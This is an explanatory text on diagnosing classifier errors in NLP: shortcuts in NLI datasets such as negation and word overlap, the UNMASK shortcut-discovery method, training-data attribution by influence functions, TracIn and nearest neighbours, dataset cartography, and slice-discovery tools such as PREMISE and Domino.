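The best-documented shortcuts come from natural language inference (NLI), where a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It labels the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" otherwise. For each premise in two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label.

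Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the labels. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. The instructions for SNLI may have added more clues. Their example of a hypothesis entailed by "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment.

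These clues inflate benchmark scores. The best of three full NLI models scored 86.5% on SNLI. It scored 93.4% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

Replacing the crowd workers with LLMs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that labels can also be predicted from the hypotheses alone when LLMs write them, in tests with three LLMs. But the problem can be avoided. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two LLMs that read only the hypothesis had F1 scores between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Such a test is most convincing when the models have been trained on the dataset, because classifiers learn their shortcuts from training data.

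The other well-known shortcut is word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three versions of it and counted the MNLI training pairs that fit or contradict each one. The pairs counted in each row include those in the rows below.

| Rule the model might learn | Pair it gets wrong | MNLI pairs that fit | MNLI pairs that contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
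| A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
| A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

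Even the 261 contradicting pairs are weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could label these pairs correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation.

The HANS test set contains 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. The overlap rules give the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly perfect on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because random guessing would score about 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

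### Letting a language model propose the shortcuts

HANS can only detect shortcuts that its designers already suspected. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both proposing possible shortcuts and testing for them. A run on MNLI costs about $10 in LLM fees and has four stages.

In the first stage, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes recurring surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a Python rule that is true or false for any pair, such as whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. Because each rule is code, it can run on the whole dataset and give the same answer every time. A second LLM, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs the faulty ones. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 rules, of which 172 remained after repairing faulty rules and removing duplicates.

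The second stage tests whether each rule predicts a label, using the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the rule is true divided by the odds when it is false. For negation words in the hypothesis, the odds ratio for "contradiction" is 2.86. About 53% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others. On 70% of the data, a rule must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test corrected for the number of rules tried. It must then pass again on the remaining 30%, which guards against coincidences. UNMASK drops rules that are true of nearly every text with the label or that predict it poorly, and keeps the ten with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision.

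So far, the results show only that the dataset contains the pattern, and a model trained on that dataset may not use the pattern. The third stage starts with a quick check on real pairs for which the rule is true but points to the wrong label. If the model chooses that label more often on these pairs than on pairs for which the rule is false, the rule goes on to the main test.

For the main test, GPT-4o edits pairs so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. A program confirms that the rule is false, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without being told what the label should be. For each accepted edit, UNMASK calculates

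Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where the label is the one that the rule predicts. Because every text is compared with its own edited version, differences between texts cancel out. UNMASK concludes that the model uses the feature if the average Δp is below −0.03 and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. In the fourth stage, the confirmed rules guide retraining.

In one MNLI example, the premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The hypothesis is that this is false because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o removed "all" twice from the premise and reworded the hypothesis to say that the temples cannot use the form because the style is unknown. The two sentences still contradict each other, but four rules that were true of the original pair are false of the edited one.

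### Which shortcuts the models used

The table lists the ten MNLI rules. The shift is BERT's average Δp in percentage points over three training runs.

| The rule is true if | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Shift | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| They share over half the words of the shorter one | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
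| Shared words make up over 40% of all their words | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| The hypothesis contains a negation word | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| Only one sentence contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| The premise contains "there", "was", "is" or "are", and the hypothesis "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
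| The premise contains "and", "but" or "however", and the hypothesis "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| Both contain an absolute word, but only one is negative | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| The premise contains "always", "all" or "every", and the hypothesis "never", "none" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten rules on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and it found word overlap and negation without any hints. Many of the nine rules confirmed on BERT describe related shortcuts, since three measure word overlap, five involve negation or absolute words, and one measures length.

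The rule with the highest odds ratio, 10, failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong pattern in the data. The general point is sound, but RoBERTa's results on the three rules above are better evidence for it. This rule had only 27 edited pairs. BERT's average shift of −7.4 points was nearly as large as the −7.9 for negation words, which had 421 pairs. With 27 pairs, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't settle whether BERT uses the rule.

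UNMASK confirmed no shortcuts on sentiment data. There were enough suitable texts to test five rules on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, all lists of words such as "terrible" or "excellent", and the average shifts were below one point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since sentiment words are legitimate evidence of sentiment. But the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so a review that lost "terrible" still contained plenty of other criticism. The result shows that BERT doesn't need these particular words, but it might still respond to them when little else is available. None of the ten IMDB rules concerned numerical ratings, although a rule could easily detect "7/10" and MiCE had found a classifier that relied on such ratings. Finding no confirmed shortcuts is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has none.

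UNMASK also doesn't show whether a feature is legitimate, so someone has to judge which of the confirmed features the model should ignore. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, it confirmed all ten rules on both models. Six of the rules contain names of religious, racial or sexual groups, which shouldn't make a comment toxic. But the largest shift, about 66 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are reasonable evidence of toxicity.

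### When an edit changes more than intended

Suppose a developer wants to test how much the toy model depends on "not" and rewrites "The film was not bad" as "The film was decent", which means about the same. "Decent" has a weight of 0, so the logit rises from −2.0 to +0.4 and the probability of "negative" falls from 0.88 to 0.40. But the edit also removed "bad", which accounts for 1.8 of the 2.4-point rise in the logit, so the test makes the effect of "not" look much larger than it is.

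Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that UNMASK's edits have the same problem, since an edit can't hold everything else in a text fixed. When several rules are true of one text, GPT-4o also tries to remove all the patterns together, as it did with the Nepalese temples, so the shift is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes. On CivilComments, they repeated the test with edits that removed only one pattern, and one of the ten rules, about interjections, then failed on BERT.

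An edit can also remove too little. The edited sentence about the temples still contains "cannot", a negation that isn't on the rule's list. If BERT treats "cannot" as it treats "not", the edit will understate how much the model depends on negation.

A more serious risk is that the edit changes the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that the label was unchanged in 49 of 50 on CivilComments and 45 of 50 on MNLI. The five MNLI failures were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely", which weakens a contradiction. A good model should then lower the probability of "contradiction", but UNMASK would count the drop as use of a shortcut. If the probability fell by 70 points on one edit in ten for this reason, the average shift would be −7 points, about as large as the one for negation words. RoBERTa was tested on the same edits, and its shifts stayed under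 3 points for the three rules that only BERT uses, so changed labels probably don't explain BERT's results on those rules. The comparison can't rule out changed labels as an explanation for the six rules that both models use.

Executable rules also limit what UNMASK can find. A program can count shared words or look for "never", but it can't easily recognise irony, a topic or a style of writing. A classifier that treats formal language as a sign of a positive review could therefore pass every test.

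### Retraining on the confirmed shortcuts

If UNMASK has identified real shortcuts, training a model not to rely on them should reduce its errors on texts where they predict the wrong label. UNMASK does this without hand-labelled groups. For each confirmed rule, it divides the training texts by label and by whether the rule is true, then draws equal numbers from each group so that the rule no longer predicts the label in the sample.

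On MNLI, the most effective repair was a form of product-of-experts training. The main model trains alongside a simple model that sees only whether each rule is true, so the main model gains little from relearning what the rules already predict. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa, while BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by about one point. Such a repair would hardly show on an ordinary test set. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the same kind of training changed the SNLI score by only 0.2 points.

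BERT still made many errors on the HANS pairs where overlap is misleading. Its accuracy rose from 10% to 55% when the hypothesis was made from the premise's words, though results varied widely between training runs. It reached only 19% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise and 35% when it was a complete phrase or clause from the premise, both still below chance.

CivilComments is divided into 16 groups, each combining a label with one of eight identities mentioned in the comments, and the relevant measure is accuracy on the worst group. Retraining only BERT's last layer on the balanced samples raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%. Retraining the last layer in the same way didn't help BERT on MNLI, so the best repair depends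 on the task.

These gains are stronger evidence for the rules than for the edits. A simpler search for single words, followed by the same statistical filter but no edits, brought the worst group to 68.2%. Restoring the interjection rule lowered the result from 71.8% to 70.7%, which is less than the variation between training runs.

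## Tracing an error to the training data

UNMASK searches a whole training set for patterns. To explain a single error, a developer can instead ask which training texts led the model to the wrong label. The obvious test is to remove one text, retrain the model and see whether the prediction changes. Testing 10,000 texts this way means training 10,000 models, so researchers estimate the effect of removing each text instead. They call this training-data attribution.

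### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an estimate from statistics. It calculates what would happen if a training text z counted slightly more in training. The effect on a test text is

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. For a classifier, it is usually −log p, where p is the probability of the reference label. The formula has three parts:

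- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training text. It shows how that text pulls on each parameter, and it tends to be large for texts that the model fits badly.
- H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss on the other training texts hardly rises.
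- ∇L(z_test) shows how that change affects the loss on the test text.

A positive result means giving z more weight would worsen the test prediction. Deleting one of n training texts reduces its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n. Koh and Liang compared such predictions with the results of retraining on images of handwritten digits. The two matched closely for logistic regression. For a small neural network that hadn't finished training, the correlation was 0.86 on the 100 most influential images.

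Koh and Liang also used the method to explain errors they had caused on purpose. They trained a model on data from about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the 24 children under ten in the data had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who hadn't, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's weights didn't make the cause obvious, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang examined a randomly chosen misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

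### TracIn on the toy model

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training process. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step. A step of size η on text z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), which lowers the loss on the test text by roughly η∇L(z) · ∇L(z_test). TracIn adds up this quantity over checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

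TracIn(z, z_test) = Σ_i η_i ∇L(w_i, z) · ∇L(w_i, z_test),

where w_i are the parameters at checkpoint i. The sign is the reverse of Koh and Liang's, so a positive score means that z helped the model towards the reference label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

This example uses the toy sentiment model with one checkpoint, a step size of 1, and only the weights of "film", "not" and "bad". The gradient for each word is (p − y)x, as in the training rule. The misclassified text "The film was not bad" has p = 0.12 and y = 1, so its gradient is −0.88 for each of the three words.

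| Training text | Label in the training data | Gradient for "film" | Gradient for "not" | Gradient for "bad" | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad film | negative | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.35 |
| Not a bad film | positive | −0.88 | −0.88 | −0.88 | +2.33 |
| Bad film | positive (a mistake) | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | +1.41 |

"Bad film" with its correct label pushes towards the error, and "Not a bad film" pushes against it more than six times as strongly.

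If the training set has many reviews like the first and none like the second, the texts that score as most harmful will be ordinary complaints with correct labels. Deleting them would be a poor repair. It is more useful to learn that nothing in the data strongly counteracts them. A developer can test this by scoring a text that isn't in the training set, which Pruthi and colleagues consider valid as long as one remembers that the text had no effect on the real training. The score of +2.33 then estimates how much such a review would have helped. The hospital errors had the same kind of cause, because the three returning children were genuine cases and the errors came from the 20 missing ones.

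A gap in the data doesn't always explain the whole error. One training step on "Not a bad film" would raise the logit of "The film was not bad" from −2.0 to +0.64 and correct the label. (The loss would fall by 1.70 rather than the estimated 2.33, because the estimate is only accurate for small steps.) But the same step would raise "The film was bad" from −1.4 to +0.36, creating a new error. More examples can't fix this, because the toy model can't combine "not" and "bad". *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes a related point about language models: the examples that influenced a model most aren't necessarily the ones to train it on next.

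### Influence functions and shortcuts in text

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) applied Koh and Liang's method to BERT in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They fine-tuned one model on 10,000 sentences from SST-2 and another on 10,000 MNLI pairs, merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label for the MNLI pairs. To check the influence estimates, they removed a tenth of the training texts, retrained, and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction.

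| Training texts removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Those that most supported the prediction | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| Those that most opposed it | +0.2% | +2.0% |
| The least influential | −1.3% | +1.0% |
| A random tenth | −1.7% | +0.1% |

The supporting texts clearly mattered in groups of 1,000, but a developer who reads the top five needs the ranking to be right at a much finer scale. The scores also refer to the label that BERT predicted, so for a misclassification, a "supporting" text is one that pushed BERT towards the wrong label.

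Han and colleagues then looked for the word-overlap shortcut. If BERT relies on overlap, the most influential training pairs should have a lot of it, whether they support the prediction or oppose it. For each test pair, they plotted the training pairs' overlap against their influence and fitted a quadratic curve. Its quadratic coefficient is positive if overlap is highest at the two extremes of influence. The average coefficient, in thousandths, was about 3.3 for pairs from the HANS test set and 0.65 for ordinary MNLI pairs. When they added "not" to HANS hypotheses, the coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53 and the coefficient for negation rose from −1.13 to +0.27, so they concluded that the two shortcuts compete.

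The method can give reason to doubt a prediction that a score counts as correct. BERT correctly labeled the pair with the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". One of the training pairs that most supported this prediction was "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price", which share words but have nothing to do with the passive. BERT may therefore have reached the right label through the shortcut.

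The curve is less helpful for telling errors from correct predictions. Its coefficient was 3.28 when BERT predicted entailment and 3.30 when BERT didn't, so the curve can't explain why overlap misled the model on one pair and not on another. Han and colleagues say that a shortcut's presence among the influential texts is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it.

### Looking up the nearest neighbours

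A much faster method is to find the training texts whose representations in the model are most similar to that of the misclassified text. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, store the numbers that BERT computes at the classification token for every training text, then search for the closest matches. They report that the method runs about 300 times as fast as influence functions on small datasets.

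In one error, the premise described a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the hypothesis said that his feet weren't touching the ground. BERT, fine-tuned on only 1,666 SNLI pairs, predicted "contradiction". The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions that mentioned colours, such as purple shorts and a black dog. LIME also gave the colour words large attributions, which supports the idea that BERT had learned to associate colours with contradiction. Training on a larger set that included hand-edited pairs corrected this error but created another shortcut. The training pairs nearest to a new error were contradictions containing "not", and accuracy on entailment pairs with a negation was 10% lower than before.

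A training text can resemble the misclassified one without having influenced the prediction, so *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) compared nearest-neighbour methods with gradient methods. One test used sentence pairs from HANS that BERT had wrongly labelled "entailment", presumably because the two sentences shared many words. The table shows the average word overlap in the ten training pairs that each method ranked highest.

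| Method | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.40 |
| Influence functions | 0.44 |
| Influence functions, normalised | 0.56 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.44 |
| Dot product of gradients, normalised | 0.56 |
| Nearest neighbours by distance | 0.57 |

The neighbours did as well as the best gradient methods here, but the two kinds of method ranked the training texts quite differently. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on language models fine-tuned for five tasks and found even less agreement, with a negligible correlation between gradient rankings and those based on text similarity. Their tasks involved generating text, and they note that classification may differ. Still, neighbours are better treated as a quick source of hypotheses to test with LIME or an edit than as a list of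 the texts that caused the error.

### Mapping how the model learned each text

Dataset cartography doesn't link a test error to particular training texts. It sorts the training texts by how the model's probability for the reference label develops. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record this probability, p_e, after each of E passes through the data, called epochs. They then calculate

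confidence μ = (1/E) Σ p_e and variability σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²].

An invented example with four epochs shows the three regions of the resulting map.

| Training text and label | p_e in epochs 1–4 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wonderful film (positive) | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.06 | Easy to learn |
| Not a bad film (positive) | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Ambiguous |
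| A wonderful film (negative) | 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Hard to learn |

Hard-to-learn texts often have wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple detector to flag texts when a classifier had low confidence in their labels, then relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged texts from each of two datasets. In SNLI, 76% of the flagged texts were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. In WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, the figures were 67% and 13%.

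The ambiguous texts were the most useful for training. A RoBERTa model trained on only the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande scored 78.7%, compared with 79.7% when trained on all the data and 73.3% when trained on a random third. On a separately collected test set, the model trained on the most ambiguous third scored 87.6%, higher than the 86.0% for the model trained on all the data. But when trained on only the most ambiguous 17%, the model learned nothing until the researchers replaced some of those texts with easy ones.

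*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that the same map can include test texts if the developer measures their probabilities after every epoch. A test error with steadily low confidence might then come from a wrong reference label or a shortcut, while one whose probability fluctuates might mean that the classifier needs more examples of that kind. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments above were on training texts.

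### Fragile estimates, outliers and cost

Koh and Liang's formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deep, wide ones. The tests used mainly images, not text. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), by Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, still described the reason for this fragility as unclear.

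One reply is to make a weaker claim, as *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) does by reading influence as the trained model's response to giving a text more weight, not as a forecast of retraining without it. This reading is easier to defend, but someone debugging a classifier usually wants to know whether the error would disappear. Another reply is that removing a single text is a poor standard for judging influence scores. Pruthi and colleagues observe that deleting one of two nearly identical training texts may change nothing, although together they matter. Retraining also gives somewhat different results each time, so *f-INE* (2025) tests whether a text's influence can be distinguished from that randomness. For an important error, removing a group of highly ranked texts and retraining several times, as Han and colleagues did, seems safer than trusting any one score.

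Outliers cause a different problem. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that the top-ranked texts are often mislabelled or atypical, and that the same ones recur for different test inputs. In the toy model, "bad film" with the wrong label scores +1.41, four times the size of the correctly labelled copy's score, only because the model fits it badly. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients makes the scores equal in size, at +0.82 and −0.82. The normalised methods in the word-overlap test, which did this, found far more overlap than the others.

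Sometimes, though, an outlier does explain the error. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified digit all had labels that the researchers had deliberately changed. For a chest X-ray, three of the ten did. The paper treats the X-ray result as meaningful because only 20% of the training labels were wrong, but ten images chosen at random would include at least three wrong labels about a third of the time.

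Memory and computing time limit what developers can compute. Storing the full Hessian for BERT would take about 12 petabytes, so every practical method approximates it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed about five minutes per test text for BERT's top five layers on a 2015 graphics card, or six days for the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2. A nearest-neighbour search took 0.2 seconds for all 1,821. The difference matters less if the developer explains only the errors. At 90.6% accuracy, the model would make about 170, which would take some 14 hours to explain.

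Using only the last layer cuts the time to under a hundredth of a second per text. But *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that effects cancel out in that layer and applies TracIn to the word embeddings instead. The computation stays manageable because a text has gradients only for the words it contains.

### Attribution in language models

Results for LLMs are mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors, unfinished training, and the definition of influence functions, since a change in the parameters doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used standard influence functions to find the training texts behind a small model's toxic output. Removing up to 10% of the training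 data reduced toxicity by no more than 10%, and removing half reduced it by only 33%.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical feature from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test sentences that the full model handled correctly and the second one didn't, so the removed sentences had evidently taught the feature. Among the ten training sentences that the methods ranked highest, up to 86% had the right feature for constructions like "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives like "The boy hurt himself". A plain keyword search scored 100% on the reflexives. Many of the methods' apparent misses were still relevant sentences, like "the boy hurt his knee".

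The rankings compared each training sentence's influence on the correct test sentence with its influence on an incorrect variant. For reflexives and words like "anymore", influence on the correct sentence alone wasn't enough. For a misclassification, one could similarly compare influence on the predicted label with influence on the reference label. However, the experiment dealt with correct outputs of small models, and nobody has shown that the percentages hold for errors.

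Errors are also harder to trace when training documents are long. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned LLMs on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. Repeated information and distracting documents made attribution worse. The evidence also sat in a small part of each document, and standard methods diluted it by averaging over the whole text. Dilution is less of a risk with single-sentence reviews than with hospital discharge summaries.

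All the gradient methods require the model's parameters and its training texts, so they can't be used on closed LLMs. The developer of a fine-tuned classifier normally has both, at least for the fine-tuning stage.

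## Finding groups of texts where errors concentrate

To find out how many errors share a cause, developers measure the classifier's error rate on slices, which are groups of texts that share a property. In slice discovery, a program takes the texts, the reference labels and the classifier's predictions, and returns groups with unusually many errors. Unlike CheckList or HANS, slice discovery doesn't require a person to suspect a particular fault first.

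### Coverage, error ratio and luck

In another invented test set of 1,000 reviews, the classifier makes 80 errors. Sixty of the reviews contain the word "not", and the classifier gets 30 of those wrong. Its error rate is 50% on this slice and 5.3% on the other 940 reviews.

Two more figures help compare slices. Coverage is the share of all errors that fall inside the slice, here 30 of 80, or 37.5%. The error ratio is the number of wrong predictions in the slice divided by the number of correct ones, here 30/30, or 1.0.

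| Slice | Texts | Errors | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 0.09 |
| Longer than 50 words | 400 | 56 | 70% | 0.16 |
| Contains "not" | 60 | 30 | 37.5% | 1.0 |
| Contains "not bad" | 12 | 10 | 12.5% | 5.0 |

Narrowing a slice tends to raise the error ratio and lower the coverage. The "not bad" slice points to a specific fault, but fixing it would remove at most 10 of the 80 errors. The long reviews contain most of the errors, but the classifier labels 86% of those reviews correctly, so length explains little. A program that ranked slices only by coverage would return the whole test set, and one that ranked them only by error ratio would return single misclassified texts.

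Very small slices can also have high error rates by chance. If the 80 errors fell completely at random and 2,000 different words each occurred in ten reviews, about 11 of those words would still have an error rate of 40% or more. Each would look like a real pattern to someone who didn't know how many words the program had tried. Chance is unlikely to explain the "not" slice, because it would put only about five errors among the slice's 60 reviews.

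To avoid reporting groups whose error rate is high only by chance, programs require a minimum size, apply a significance test or, most convincingly, measure the error rate again on new texts. *CB-SLICE* (2026) warns that some discovered groups reflect noise. It ranks groups by how consistent their mispredictions are and how similar their members are, and penalizes very small ones.

### Word patterns that separate errors from correct predictions

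PREMISE, a program by Hedderich and colleagues, compares the texts a classifier got wrong with those it got right and looks for combinations of words, such as "how" with "many", that are more common in one group than in the other. It chooses them by minimum description length, the principle that the best model of some data is the one for which the model and the data can be described together most briefly.

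Suppose someone has to record which of N texts contain a certain word, and n of them do. This takes log₂ C(N, n) bits, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n texts from N. If the reader already knows which predictions were wrong, the record can have two parts, one for the errors and one for the correct predictions:

log₂ C(N_wrong, n_wrong) + log₂ C(N_right, n_right).

For "not" in the invented test set, the single record takes 323 bits and the two-part record takes 73 + 187 = 260 bits, which is 63 fewer. The more unevenly a word is spread between errors and correct predictions, the more bits the two-part record saves.

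| Word | Errors containing it | Correct predictions containing it | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 30 of 80 | 30 of 920 | 63 |
| "film" | 48 of 80 | 552 of 920 | 3 |
| A rare word | 4 of 80 | 6 of 920 | 8 |

Describing each pattern also takes bits. Picking one word out of a vocabulary of 2,000 takes about 11 bits, and there is some further fixed overhead. Only "not" saves more bits than it takes to describe. "Film" is equally common in both groups, and the rare word is one of the lucky finds described above. A larger vocabulary offers more chances of a lucky find, but naming each word also takes more bits.

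PREMISE starts with single words. At each step it makes whichever addition or merger shortens the total description most, and it stops when no change would shorten it. A pattern that repeats what another covers saves little, so the final list stays short. Patterns can include alternatives, such as "what" with any one of "color", "colors" and "colour", which PREMISE finds by looking for words with similar embeddings. It also discards candidates that fail a significance test at the 0.01 level. Hedderich's team concedes that this kind of search has no proper correction for the number of patterns tried, so they rely on description length to remove false positives that pass the test.

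*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) compares PREMISE with more than ten other methods on artificial data with planted patterns. Some of the other methods hadn't finished a run after 12 hours. The remaining seven did poorly, often returning thousands of patterns when only a few existed. On artificial text, PREMISE's F1 score for recovering the planted patterns stayed above 0.92. Because these patterns were the kind of word combinations PREMISE is designed to find, the experiment tests how well it searches more than whether real faults take that form.

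The first case study on real data concerned visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. One model, Visual7W, chose the right answer from four options 54% of the time. Its error patterns included "how many", "what color", "on top of" and "what does … say", which suggest trouble with counting, colours, positions and reading signs. PREMISE also found the counting pattern in the errors of a newer model, LXMERT, but found no patterns about colour or position.

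Some patterns identified questions that the model got right too easily. "Who took the photo?" looks hard, but the answer in the dataset is nearly always "photographer". Questions about the time on a clock usually had "unknown word" as their reference answer, because the model's vocabulary was too small to include the real answer. Visual7W's useless answer of "unknown word" was therefore counted as correct, and a search through only its errors would have missed this fault.

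The second case study was on named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text. A model trained on CoNLL-2003 had an F1 score of 0.93 on that dataset but only 0.61 on OntoNotes, which is more varied. PREMISE took a few hours to describe the errors with 190 patterns. Anchors, which explains one prediction at a time, took several days and produced 4,100 patterns, many redundant. The PREMISE patterns included "Wall Street" and the possessive "'s", which the two datasets label differently. They also included the words "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel", which came from Bible excerpts in OntoNotes that nobody had labelled.

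To test whether the patterns were useful, the team took the top 50, drew five OntoNotes training sentences for each and fine-tuned the model on them. Its F1 score rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 after fine-tuning on randomly chosen sentences. The difference persisted over 20 repetitions. Some of the gain may come from learning OntoNotes' labelling conventions, including its gaps, rather than from getting better at recognising names.

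*iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022) finds word rules in a simpler way. It trains a random forest, a set of small decision trees, to predict which texts the classifier gets wrong. It keeps the words and short phrases that help the prediction, usually fewer than 500, and measures the error rate for each one and for combinations. It reports a rule only if the rule covers at least 5% of the texts and has an above-average error rate, and it includes a p-value or a confidence interval. In the invented test set, "not bad" gives a clearer diagnosis than "not", but only "not" would meet the 5% minimum.

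A rule that describes where errors concentrate is only a starting point for explaining them. For example, a model trained on sentence pairs from government documents scored 80% on more of the same and 72% on travel writing. It did especially badly on pairs containing "island", a word that occurred in just 15 training pairs. The lack of examples may explain some of these errors, but "island" had little to do with at least one of them. That pair required the model to connect "financial center" with "banks", and "financial" occurred more than 1,000 times in the training data.

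### Grouping texts by meaning

Clustering methods compare embeddings of whole texts instead of words, so they can group two complaints about a dull film even if the complaints have no important word in common.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, combine similarity of meaning with similarity of error. Their method, Domino, is a mixture model, which assumes that each example comes from one of several hidden groups. It looks for the groups that make the data most probable, where the score for an example in group S is

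P(S) · P(embedding | S) · P(reference label | S)^γ · P(prediction | S)^γ.

The exponent γ sets how much weight the method gives the labels. With γ near 0, the method groups examples by meaning only, so reviews of the same restaurant would end up together whether or not the classifier got them right. With a large γ, it nearly sorts the examples into the cells of the confusion matrix. At intermediate values, a group might consist of similar positive texts that the classifier classifies as negative.

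The evaluation of Domino used 1,235 purpose-built test cases drawn from images and medical time series, not text. Each had a known slice on which a model did badly. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It did less well where a model relied on a shortcut, and simply dividing images by the cells of the confusion matrix worked better in those cases.

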